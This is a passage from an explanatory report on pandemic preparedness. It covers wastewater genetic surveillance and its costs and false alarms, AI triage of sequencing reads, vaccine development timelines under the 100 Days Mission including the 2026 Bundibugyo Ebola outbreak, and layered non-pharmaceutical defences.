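The right value of *K* depends on the pathogen. A few reads may convince an analyst if they match a well-known virus, but an unknown virus may require enough reads to piece together much of its genome. Grimm and colleagues considered thresholds from 10 to 1,000 reads, which in this example would trigger the alarm with between 0.01% and 1% of people infected. The formula also assumes that people start shedding the virus as soon as they catch it and that sampling is continuous. With one sample a week, the alarm could come several days later than the formula predicts.

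### Published estimates and costs

Grimm and colleagues calculated *A* for real viruses by combining 481 sequenced wastewater samples with estimates of how many people had each infection at the time. Many of them worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a group that began in an MIT laboratory and is now called SecureBio Detection. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) set out the original proposal.

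The estimates of *A* for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, are based on three earlier studies of wastewater from California and Ohio. They range from 3.8 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million, a difference of about 600 times. The table shows the formula's results for these values, assuming an alarm at 100 reads and infections that double every 3.5 days. The rows are named after the lead researchers on the original studies.

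| Wastewater study | *A* for SARS-CoV-2 | Share infected at the threshold, 1 billion reads a week | Share infected at the threshold, 10 billion reads a week | The same 10 billion reads, after a one-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | 2.4 in 10 million | 0.43% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Rothman | about 6 in 100 million | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| Spurbeck | 3.8 in 10 billion | Not reached | 26% | Too late to matter |

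With the best of these values, ten billion reads a week would give a useful warning, but with the worst, a quarter of the population would catch the virus before the warning came. Grimm and colleagues suspect that the differences come partly from the sewers, where rainwater, temperature and travel time affect what reaches the sampling point, and partly from laboratory methods. A new programme may therefore not be as sensitive as an existing one. Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by putting a known quantity of something harmless into the sewer. In *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* (2024), Kohle, Petersen and colleagues flushed ten trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet and sampled the inlet of the treatment plant for the next seven hours.

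The number of reads needed also depends on the virus. In the Rothman data, detecting norovirus, which infects the gut, by the time 1% of people had caught it would take fewer than a million reads a week, compared with 1.7 billion for SARS-CoV-2. Influenza did not appear in the untargeted data, partly because little of it was circulating. A new respiratory virus might be as easy to find as norovirus or as hard to find as influenza, so we don't know how many reads it would take to detect the next respiratory pandemic early.

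Grimm and colleagues also estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site, using published prices and an alarm threshold of 100 reads. Each range covers the different wastewater studies.

| Virus and method | Alarm by the time 1% have caught it | Alarm by the time 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2.0 million to over $1 billion |
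| SARS-CoV-2, hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Detecting an outbreak when 0.01% of people are infected, rather than 1%, takes 100 times as many sequencing reads. If infections double every 3.5 days, the alarm would come about 23 days earlier. For SARS-CoV-2, based on the most favourable study, this would cost an extra $1.8 million a year at each site. The earlier warning could be worth much more than that in a severe pandemic, but a city would also have to pay for it in years without one.

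Hybrid capture is much cheaper because it raises the share of useful reads. It multiplied the estimate of *A* for SARS-CoV-2 by 65 in one study and by 750,000 in the other, a difference Grimm and colleagues couldn't explain. These savings apply only to viruses the probes target. Norovirus was not a target, and capture lowered its estimate fivefold in one study and raised it 25-fold in the other.

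Their model implies a price of about 90 cents per million reads at high volume, so the ten billion reads a week in the worked example would cost a little under half a million dollars a year. Funding for the Nucleic Acid Observatory provides a rough check on that price. In 2025 it received $3.03 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy to expand to three sequencing runs a week, each of roughly 25 billion reads. That is just under 80 cents per million reads if the money covers one year. Neither figure is a 2026 price, and sequencing has generally become cheaper over time.

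### What running systems have found

CASPER is the largest public source of untargeted wastewater sequencing data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected between December 2023 and December 2025. The samples came from 27 sites that serve 13 million people in nine states. The network sequenced each one to a depth of about a billion read pairs (each pair comes from the two ends of one fragment). The amounts of SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus rose and fell in line with PCR measurements and clinical data. The network also detected West Nile virus, measles and, during the first outbreaks in American dairy cattle, H5N1 bird flu.

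By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times, the first time from a single case in an area of more than a million people. The formula predicts much lower sensitivity. At CASPER's depth, with *A* at one in ten million, about 100 people in a city of that size would have to be infected for the expected number of reads to reach one. The infected person in the first detection may have shed an unusual amount of virus, or the laboratory may have been lucky. SecureBio says it can't estimate its sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases its sites missed.

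An 18-month study found similar viruses but weaker evidence that sequencing measures them accurately. It covered 78 weekly samples of about 1.1 billion reads each, and also found H5N1 in the spring of 2024. According to PREreview, a platform for reviews of unpublished papers, its SARS-CoV-2 counts agreed only moderately with a precise form of PCR. The PCR results accounted for 42% to 47% of the variation in the sequencing results. Sequencing at this depth can detect a virus but can't yet measure precisely how much of it is present.

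In 2026 the company Biobot and researchers at Baylor College of Medicine monitored viruses in American cities during the football World Cup, while a large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) is the company's account. Over ten weeks, the programme sequenced 579 samples from 14 sites serving about 14 million people. It used hybrid capture with probes for more than 3,000 viruses and found 983 viral species, of which 133 were relevant to human health. It detected measles in places both with and without reported cases. It did not detect Ebola or any similarly dangerous virus. In Houston, the amount of SARS-CoV-2 closely tracked emergency department visits.

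Baylor had already been using the method in Texas for several years. MacNeil's *A Wastewater Surveillance Program Sounds the Alarm on Avian Influenza* reports that Baylor's programme there had detected more than 400 human and animal viruses, and that it found H5N1 in ten Texan cities.

Sampling closer to people may give a stronger signal. SecureBio's swab programme in Boston had collected over 16,000 nasal swabs by March 2026 and found four strains of ordinary coronaviruses and more than a dozen types of the common cold virus. The team recovered nearly complete genomes for many of these, which is much harder to do from sewage. An early comparison, done with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the company Ginkgo, found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane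 wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that detection can depend less on who is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the signal.

England has wide coverage but is at an earlier stage. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) samples the wastewater of around 25 million people through its PRISM programme, using a network it built to look for polio. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes tests for common viruses such as norovirus, influenza and SARS-CoV-2, alongside untargeted sequencing. The tests show whether a virus is present but don't yet track trends, and the agency still has to check their reliability before using the data more widely. The agency has £3 million over two years to add sites such as hospitals and transport hubs.

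All the viruses named in these programmes were already known. The results are good evidence that sequencing can find rare viruses nobody was specifically testing for, but only indirect evidence that a programme would recognise a new virus in time.

### What AI adds

As laboratories sequence more, analysts have more suspicious reads to examine. SecureBio now gives the reads its software flags to leading AI models, which also receive background information, a search tool for genetic databases and written instructions for judging the reads. The models handle the clear-cut cases and leave the rest to people, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. That figure doesn't show how often a model dismisses a read that an expert would have pursued, and such a mistake could easily go unnoticed. SecureBio could test for it by mixing sequences from simulated outbreaks into real data and counting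 how many the models and the experts each miss.

Detecting signs of genetic engineering is a separate problem. Genetic engineers often join pieces from different organisms, so a read may match a human virus at one end and something unrelated at the other. Software can search for such joins. But a single read is too short to show what the rest of the genome looks like, so the Nucleic Acid Observatory developed a program that pieces together the surrounding sequence from other reads. In July 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported that the program had worked very well on a suspicious sequence that combined SARS-CoV-2 with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. The test was useful, but one example is too few to estimate how often the method fails.

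An attacker might also avoid leaving such a join. As with DNA screening, software may not recognise a sequence that someone has disguised with AI. Analysts could instead look for any unknown sequence whose share of the reads keeps growing. They would need many reads over several weeks and would have to rule out harmless bacteria and viruses that also multiply in sewers.

Researchers have trained AI models on genetic sequences from sewage with such problems in mind. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs. A model that has learned what sewage normally contains might help software detect anything unusual. The developers of METAGENE-1 called it an initial step. Good scores on stored sequences would be weak evidence of its value in a running programme, where nearly every sample is harmless and even a small error rate creates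 a lot of work.

AI could also combine wastewater results with clinic visits, travel data and other sources, so that several weak signals together give convincing evidence of an outbreak. Most of this is still a plan. OpenAI is offering selected developers access to its life-sciences model for early detection, among other uses, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has made early detection one of its first two aims, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). UKHSA already uses AI tools for a narrower task, and credits them with helping it distinguish norovirus strains in different parts of the country.

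### False alarms

Wastewater measurements vary widely even without an outbreak. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) simulated a population in which a constant number of people shed the virus. The concentration in the sewage still varied, because people shed different amounts. A sudden rise may therefore mean only that one person who sheds a lot of virus used the toilet before the sample was taken.

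Even a low error rate causes trouble when real emergencies are rare. If a network tests 30 sites every week and 1% of its samples produce a false alarm, it will raise about 16 false alarms a year, perhaps for decades before a real pandemic. If every alarm had to pass a second, independent test with the same error rate, there would be one false alarm roughly every six years. The second test would take some time, but without it health officials would soon learn to ignore the network.

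Repeating the test doesn't help when the genetic material is present but comes from a harmless source. During the World Cup programme, rubella appeared at only one site. The amount stayed flat, whereas in an outbreak it would normally rise or fall, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. The team then found that a facility in the area made rubella antibodies and viral proteins. Matus and Harrison concluded that the facility was the most likely source, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

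Other innocent sources have appeared elsewhere. Some of the reads that Grimm and colleagues assigned to HIV may have come from laboratory tools built from parts of the virus. Near an international airport, CASPER found mumps virus that exactly matched a vaccine strain used only outside the United States, probably from someone vaccinated shortly before flying. A PCR test for mumps might have shown only that the virus was present. Detailed sequences help analysts dismiss alarms like these, but analysts can't ignore material that looks laboratory-made, because an engineered pathogen would look like that too.

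### Places and pathogens that surveillance misses

The CASPER sites in the 2026 paper served about 4% of the American population, and PRISM covers over 40% of people in England. An outbreak that starts elsewhere can spread for weeks before an infected person reaches a monitored area. The formula for the detection threshold applies only from that point. Many homes are not connected to a sewage works. The Gansu study suggests sampling drains or discharge points where sewers are incomplete, though each sampling point covers fewer people and requires its own checks.

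Coverage can also disappear when funding ends. A regional wastewater partnership in San Diego closed in December 2025 when its federal money ran out, according to Wastewater Digest's *County of San Diego launches in-house wastewater disease surveillance with public dashboard* (2026). The county's new laboratory took over at three plants, initially testing for SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus. San Diego had trained staff and a new building, but a poorer county might have stopped testing its wastewater.

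Wastewater sequencing helps least with a disease that quickly puts people in hospital. In the worked example, the laboratory reports the virus when 4,000 people in a city of one million have caught it. If 5% of infected people need hospital care ten days after infection, nearly 30 patients would already be in hospital by the time of the report. A doctor who ordered broad sequencing for one of them might identify the virus first.

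Sequencing could be most valuable against pathogens that spread for a long time before anyone falls seriously ill. The Nucleic Acid Observatory is especially worried about a virus like HIV that spreads faster. Laboratory speed would matter much less for such a virus, because if infections doubled every three months, a two-week delay would raise the number of people infected by only about 11%. The difficulty would be detecting the virus at all. Several viruses that cause long-lasting infections, including hepatitis C and herpes simplex, produced no reads in at least two of the four wastewater datasets that Grimm and colleagues examined.

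In *Detection, persistence, and rising prevalence of oncogenic viruses revealed by wastewater metagenomics*, Prakash, Perez and colleagues (2026) tracked cancer-causing viruses in sewage, but they used hybrid capture, which relied on probes for those viruses. An unknown, slow-acting virus might be easier to find in blood. SecureBio has begun studying how to monitor donated blood, though it still gives priority to wastewater and swabs.

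### Alarms that nobody acts on

During the World Cup, Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to tell its partners about a worrying detection. Health departments then asked how far they could trust a result at low concentration, what a positive result meant and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. They didn't know what technical measures, such as the number of reads, implied for their decisions. Matus and Harrison say that helping departments interpret results was the part of the work they most underestimated, and they now think it needs more investment than the sequencing. Their company sells wastewater monitoring, so their admission that its results were hard to use is more persuasive than its claims of success.

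Funding has mostly gone to detection so far. The 2025 grant that gave the Nucleic Acid Observatory $3.03 million for sequencing also set aside $50,000 for responding if the group found something seriously concerning. Health departments have their own budgets, but an official also needs to know what to do about 100 unfamiliar reads from one sewage works.

Officials could settle some questions in advance, such as which laboratory will confirm a result, how many reads justify a second sample, and what evidence is enough to warn hospitals before the public. Infections grow as fast while officials deliberate as they do while a laboratory works. In the worked example, another week of discussion would raise the share of people infected from 0.4% to 1.6%. Waiting for more certainty is still sometimes right, because a false warning can also do harm.

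## Developing vaccines, treatments and tests faster

Once scientists have identified a new pathogen, people still have to make, test and deliver medical countermeasures against it. Vaccines usually take the longest. Before COVID-19, developing a vaccine and getting it approved had taken at least four years, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days.

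### From a genetic sequence to a dose

Developers first choose an antigen, the part of the pathogen that the vaccine will present to the immune system. For COVID-19 they chose the spike protein on the virus's surface. They then put the genetic instructions for the antigen into a platform, a delivery system they can reuse across vaccines. Some platforms use mRNA, a short-lived genetic message that the body's cells read to make the antigen. Others use a harmless virus to carry the instructions. Design is quick once a platform is ready. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

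Researchers then test the vaccine in the laboratory and in animals to check that it provokes an immune response and to look for signs of harm, while a factory makes a first batch pure enough to give to people. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the genome was published.

Human trials normally have three phases. In Phase 1, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the vaccine so that researchers can check its safety and compare doses. Phase 2 measures the immune response in a larger group. In Phase 3, researchers randomly give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. A regulator then reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the vaccine.

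The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first to complete these steps with a full efficacy trial, when the UK authorised it on 2 December 2020.

| Stage of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Genome to first volunteer: design, laboratory and animal tests, first batch | 11 January to 23 April | 103 |
| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 23 April to 27 July | 95 |
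| Start of the large trial to first efficacy result | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| Further safety data, review and authorisation | 9 November to 2 December | 23 |
| Total | | 326 |

Manufacturing has no row of its own because the companies started it before they knew whether the vaccine worked. That saved months, but they risked having to throw the doses away. The first patient outside a trial received a dose six days after authorisation, but distribution to the rest of the world took years.

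The large trial is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Roughly,

*weeks of follow-up = cases needed / (people given the placebo × weekly risk of illness)*

Suppose the researchers need 150 cases in a placebo group of 20,000 people. If one person in a thousand falls ill each week, the trial gains 20 cases a week and takes seven and a half weeks. If the risk is half that, it takes 15 weeks. The time between doses adds to this. An effective lockdown protects the public but slows the trial, because fewer participants fall ill.

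### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the 326 days to 100. GloPID-R describes the 100 days as starting when scientists have sequenced a pathogen or recognised the need for a vaccine, and ending when the first doses become available. The wider 100 Days Mission also covers tests and treatments, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks progress on all three.

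In 2020, the hundredth day fell on 20 April, three days before the first volunteer received the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Without the large trial, the process would still have taken 221 days. Even a developer that reached its first volunteer as fast as Moderna and needed 23 days for review would have only 12 days left to test the vaccine in people. Much of the work therefore has to happen before the pathogen appears, and some of it after the first people have been vaccinated, because doing the same steps faster is not enough.

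CEPI's *What will it take?* lists five areas that need innovation, beginning with a library of prototype vaccines. Developers choose representative viruses from a family, then build and test vaccines against them. If a related virus starts an outbreak, they can put the new virus's antigen into a design they already understand. According to Devex, CEPI has suggested preparing 10 to 15 candidates for each of ten virus families, which would leave at least 15 families to other organisations.

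The library would be of limited use without people and factories ready to test and produce its vaccines. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) recommends that developers take library vaccines through early human trials in advance. It also recommends that regulators assess a platform as a whole, so that each new vaccine on it needs less review, and that factories be kept "warm", with staff and equipment already in use. Trial sites need regular work too. In 2023, CEPI helped set up a research network in West Africa that can run large trials of vaccines against known threats such as Lassa fever (CEPI, *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*). The same sites could then test a vaccine against a new threat.

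After the outbreak begins, developers would adapt the prototype, make doses and run small trials. Regulators might then allow emergency use for people at high risk while the large trials continue. The first recipients would get a vaccine known to provoke an immune response but not yet known to prevent the disease. This risk is reasonable if the disease is deadly and research on related viruses has shown which immune responses protect people, but much harder to justify if either condition is missing.

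Some vaccines may also be impossible to make quickly. Scientists have had the genetic sequence of HIV since 1985 and still have no vaccine against it. The library relies on the next pandemic virus resembling one that developers have already learned to handle. A natural virus may well do so, but an attacker could choose a pathogen from a neglected family or alter the antigen that existing vaccines target.

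If vaccines can be developed faster, the benefits could be very large. CEPI's Melanie Saville told Healio (2022) that 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 by the time the first vaccine became available, compared with 200,000 at day 100. A vaccine at day 100 could have saved fewer people than the 1.4 million who died in between, because some would have died while waiting for a dose. It could also have saved more, because most of the pandemic's deaths came after 2020, when an earlier start to vaccination would still have helped.

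*100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* estimates from modelling that a vaccine within 100 days could have prevented 8.33 million deaths, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, provided that governments also took other measures to slow the spread. Extra investment in factories and health systems would have raised the figure by about a third, to 11.01 million. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* argues that faster development would shorten the period when vaccines are scarce and poorer countries have to wait. But an earlier vaccine doesn't create more factory capacity, so shortening that period depends on the same investment.

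### Which steps AI can shorten

If AI makes a step that takes *t* days run *s* times faster, then

*new total = old total − t × (1 − 1/s)*

The saving can't exceed *t*, however large *s* becomes. The table applies this to the 2020 timeline, using Moderna's two days for the design step.

| Hypothetical improvement | Most it could save from the 326 days |
|---|---|
| Instant design | 2 days |
| Reaching the first volunteer in half the time | About 50 days |
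| Running the large trial where twice as many people fall ill | About 50 days |
| Avoiding a candidate that fails in the large trial, when there is no backup | About 300 days |

Instant design would save less than 1% of the total. Halving the time to the first volunteer would help more, but much of that time goes on growing cells, waiting for animals' immune systems to respond, and making and checking a batch. Better software can plan this work and remove gaps between steps, but it can't make a mouse produce antibodies sooner. Some gains will come from ordinary engineering. PDA Letter, a pharmaceutical manufacturing magazine, reported an unpublished suggestion by Oxford researchers that changes to their platform could cut its manufacturing time to 45 days.

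AI could shorten large trials by forecasting where infections will rise, so that researchers can recruit there. In the earlier example, a site with twice the weekly risk would need half the follow-up. If the forecast is wrong, researchers could end up recruiting where the outbreak is already fading.

The largest possible saving comes from choosing candidates that work. If each of *n* candidates has an independent chance *p* of success, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

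*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If three candidates each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If AI helped developers raise each candidate's chance to 45%, that figure would be 83%, the same as testing five of the original candidates. In practice these chances aren't independent, since vaccines that target the same part of a virus can fail for the same reason. But better predictions from AI would be worth having even if they took weeks to compute.

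Computer-aided design has already produced a vaccine that passed its trials. In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington had designed by computer. In a Phase 3 comparison, it produced a stronger antibody response than the AstraZeneca vaccine, which supports the hope that computer-aided design will yield better candidates. It offers less support for the hope of faster ones, because it still had to go through manufacture and trials and arrived 18 months after the first COVID-19 vaccine.

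### What Rosalind Biodefense has produced

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. In late May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and it opened the model to selected government partners. This is a form of trusted access, meaning that defenders get a capable model before or instead of the public. As OpenAI describes the work, three of its partners are concerned with countermeasures:

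- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible countermeasures. Its scientists are examining whether OpenAI's tools can help them interpret data and identify stronger candidates.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for engineering proteins. The aim is to screen altered enzymes faster, both for treatments and for studying new threats.
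- CEPI has access to the model for the 100 Days Mission, including its work on Ebola.

These are plans and early uses. Livermore's project has the most promising aim, because finding stronger candidates could save far more time than designing them faster. The laboratory could show that it works by having scientists choose candidates with and without the model, then comparing how many from each group pass the same animal tests.

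The results in OpenAI's *Rosalind* are benchmark gains in "performance per token", a token being a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They range from 4.42% on a general life-sciences benchmark to 53.7% on one called Genebench. These gains suggest that the model has become more efficient at research tasks on a computer, but they are not evidence that it has improved a vaccine, treatment or test. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from June 2026, says the partnerships will help "generate evidence" on how AI can strengthen biological resilience, so the programme was still seeking that evidence.

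A physical experiment with an earlier model offers somewhat firmer evidence. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to direct an automated laboratory. This setup cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%, a saving that would let researchers test more candidates for the same money. Buntz notes, however, that the result came from the whole system, which included laboratory robots, access to scientific literature and people who prepared the samples.

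### The Bundibugyo outbreak

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested the 100 Days Mission. Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. The best known, Zaire ebolavirus, has a licensed vaccine called Ervebo. Bundibugyo virus caused this outbreak. It had no licensed vaccine, although its outbreaks in 2007 and 2012 had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients.

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) reports that the first known patient was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. The local laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. The national laboratory then used broader methods to examine the samples and identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. By that day, officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.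 Reuters (2026) reported that WHO soon concluded the virus had probably been spreading for about two months.

WHO dates its declaration of an international emergency over the Bundibugyo virus outbreak to 17 May, though its first notice on the outbreak says 16 May. The first countermeasure the response lacked was a suitable test. WHO later gave an emergency listing to the first molecular test for the virus, according to Qazinform's *Moderna begins Phase 1 trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*.

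On 1 June, no vaccine against the virus was in clinical development. CEPI (2026) announced that day that it would fund three candidates, each on a different platform. The table gives the number of days since the virus was identified on 15 May. Case counts are confirmed cases in Congo unless marked otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Vaccine work | Cases reported around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
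| 15 May | 0 | National laboratory identifies the virus | 246 suspected |
| 1 June | 17 | CEPI announces funding for three candidates | Over 900 suspected, including Uganda |
| July | 47 to 77 | First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine | Over 2,500 |
| 4 August | 81 | Moderna announces its first volunteers | Over 3,000 |
| 27 August | 104 | Health workers start to receive Ervebo | 5,794 |
| October | 139 to 169 | Efficacy trial begins with Ervebo | Between 6,757 (7 September) and 11,000 (17 November) |
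| 30 November | 199 | Oxford's vaccine enters the efficacy trial | Over 12,100 |

By day 100, 23 August, two vaccines designed for the virus had been given to volunteers, but no regulator had authorised either and no efficacy trial had begun.

The early steps went quickly. Oxford's team took its vaccine "from concept to clinic in just eight weeks", according to one of its scientists quoted in Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The vaccine used the same carrier virus as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The Serum Institute of India had already made about 620,000 doses when the first volunteer received one. Moderna (2026) also began making extra doses during its Phase 1 trial of about 80 people in Canada, so that larger trials could follow without a wait.

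About four months then passed between the first dose of Oxford's vaccine and its entry into the efficacy trial. In that time researchers gathered safety and immune data, WHO's advisers reviewed them, and the Congolese regulator gave its approval. The trial, called Tumaini, started in October. Some of this caution was necessary because healthy people would be taking a new product. But the developers already had a design and doses by July, so a better design or more doses would not have brought the date forward.

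From 7 September to 30 November, each week of delay coincided with an average of nearly 450 new confirmed cases and more than 220 deaths in Congo, based on counts from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). A vaccine would have prevented only some of these cases and deaths, and only if it worked and reached the right people.

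Ebola affects far fewer people than COVID-19 did, so a trial in the general population would take too long to collect enough cases. The Tumaini trial instead uses ring vaccination. When doctors confirm a case, researchers offer vaccination to that person's contacts, who are much more likely than others to fall ill. The trial can test several vaccines under one set of procedures. A similar trial showed that Ervebo worked against Zaire ebolavirus during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

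Ervebo was the first vaccine in the Tumaini trial because it already existed. Technology Networks' *Existing Vaccine May Help Counter Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that antibodies from people who had received it blocked Bundibugyo virus from entering cells in the laboratory. Protection is therefore plausible, but WHO says nobody has established it in people. Congo nevertheless received 50,000 doses for health workers and other front-line staff and 20,000 for the trial, according to Bénin Web TV's *RDC : CEPI finance un candidat-vaccin contre Bundibugyo* (2026). Giving an unproven vaccine to the people at greatest risk is close to what the 100 Days Mission proposes, except that Ervebo had a long safety record.

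The outbreak also supports CEPI's policy of backing several vaccine candidates at once. In June, WHO considered the candidate from IAVI (2026), a non-profit research organisation, the most promising. It used the same platform as Ervebo, which can protect people soon after a single dose. But IAVI first had to prepare a stock of seed virus to manufacture the vaccine, and the Oxford and Moderna candidates moved ahead of it for Tumaini. CEPI has since added a fourth and a fifth candidate, and nobody yet knows whether any of the five protects people.

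Treatments reached patients sooner because researchers could start with existing drugs. Since July, the PARTNERS trial has been testing an antibody treatment, the antiviral remdesivir, and the two together, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*. A separate trial is testing whether the antiviral pill obeldesivir prevents illness after exposure. In November, WHO expected the first treatment results within months and the vaccine results in early 2027.

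A vaccine result by mid-March 2027 would come 303 days after the virus was identified. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine also took 303 days to go from genome to efficacy result in 2020. The comparison is rough, since Ebola trials need confirmed cases and their contacts, and this outbreak is in a conflict zone. But it suggests that faster early development has not yet made the whole process much faster.

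Qazinform's *Ebola death toll in DR Congo rises to 6,162* (2026) reported that 6,162 people had died by 1 December. Even a successful vaccine will be difficult to deliver. Attackers have targeted health workers, and many new patients had not been monitored as contacts, according to WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026). Ring vaccination misses anyone who isn't on a contact list. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has called for prices close to the cost of manufacture. The vaccine alliance Gavi has agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of Oxford's vaccine, and Moderna has promised poorer countries at least 500,000 doses at reduced prices.

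There is no sign so far that AI shortened any of this. CEPI had access to GPT-Rosalind from the end of May, but Teresa Lambe, who leads Oxford's vaccine work, credited years of earlier research and longstanding partnerships. AI might have helped most before the outbreak, by drawing attention to a known and deadly virus that had no vaccine in trials, though developing one would still have required funding.

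### Money between emergencies

A vaccine against a virus that isn't currently spreading has few customers, so preparation depends on governments and charities. The United States has been an unreliable funder. In August 2025, its health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that such vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. They were better at preventing serious illness than at stopping infection, but preventing serious illness matters most in a pandemic. The cancellations also weakened work on one of the fastest platforms for developing vaccines.

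Ten months later, the US State Department committed $50 million to CEPI's Bundibugyo programme. By then CEPI had committed over $60 million to four candidates, including Moderna's mRNA vaccine. The US money was for the whole programme, so it didn't change US policy on mRNA. It was about a tenth of the value of the cancelled projects and came after the outbreak had started. Emergency money can pay for doses and trials, but not for the years of earlier preparation that would have taken a Bundibugyo vaccine through Phase 1 before May.

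The Trump administration's budget request for 2027 would protect countermeasure development and the national stockpile but cut $356 million from the federal preparedness office, Buntz reports. It would also end a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. If Congress agrees, the country could have vaccines and drugs in storage but fewer hospitals ready to give them to patients. CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion for 2027 to 2031, or $500 million a year, which is about the amount the United States cancelled in August 2025.

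## Slowing spread and keeping essential services running

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late for a fast respiratory virus. Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it (Esvelt, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, 2022). A virus that someone released at several airports at once would spread even faster. Until a countermeasure exists, people need protection that doesn't depend on which pathogen is spreading. Filters can provide it because they physically trap particles.

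Much of the thinking about this kind of protection comes from a paper by Esvelt, the MIT biologist and SecureBio co-founder who criticised the gaps in American DNA screening rules. It proposes three lines of defence against people who might deliberately start pandemics. Governments would *delay* them by discouraging research that identifies pandemic-capable viruses and by requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders. They would *detect* outbreaks early by sequencing wastewater at airports. They would *defend* the population by blocking infections, chiefly with protective equipment, cleaner air and germicidal light.

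Esvelt thinks vaccines and drugs are too unreliable to come first, since they fail against some viruses and attackers could engineer others to resist them. He argues that even a tiny chance of a civilisation-threatening attack is intolerable, though he doesn't consider one especially likely. He wants equipment good enough for a disease that kills 90% of the people it infects, so some of his requirements are much stricter than a pandemic like COVID-19 would call for.

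### How partial measures combine

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above one and shrinks when it is below one. If *R* starts at 3 and one measure cuts transmission by 40%, *R* falls to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A second such measure cuts the remaining transmission by 40%, bringing *R* to 1.08, and a third brings it to 0.65.

The effect on speed follows from

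*doubling time = generation interval × ln 2 / ln R*

where the generation interval is the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses an interval of 5.5 days, which gives the 3.5-day doubling time of the earlier wastewater example.

| Measures, each cutting transmission by 40% | *R* | Doubling time | Time for daily infections to grow a thousandfold |
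|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| One | 1.8 | 6.5 days | 65 days |
| Two | 1.08 | 50 days | 16 months |
| Three | 0.65 | Infections halve every 9 days | Never |

The first measure gains a month and the second more than a year. With two measures in place, daily infections would rise about fourfold during a 100-day vaccine programme. With only one, they would rise more than 40,000-fold if there were enough people to infect.

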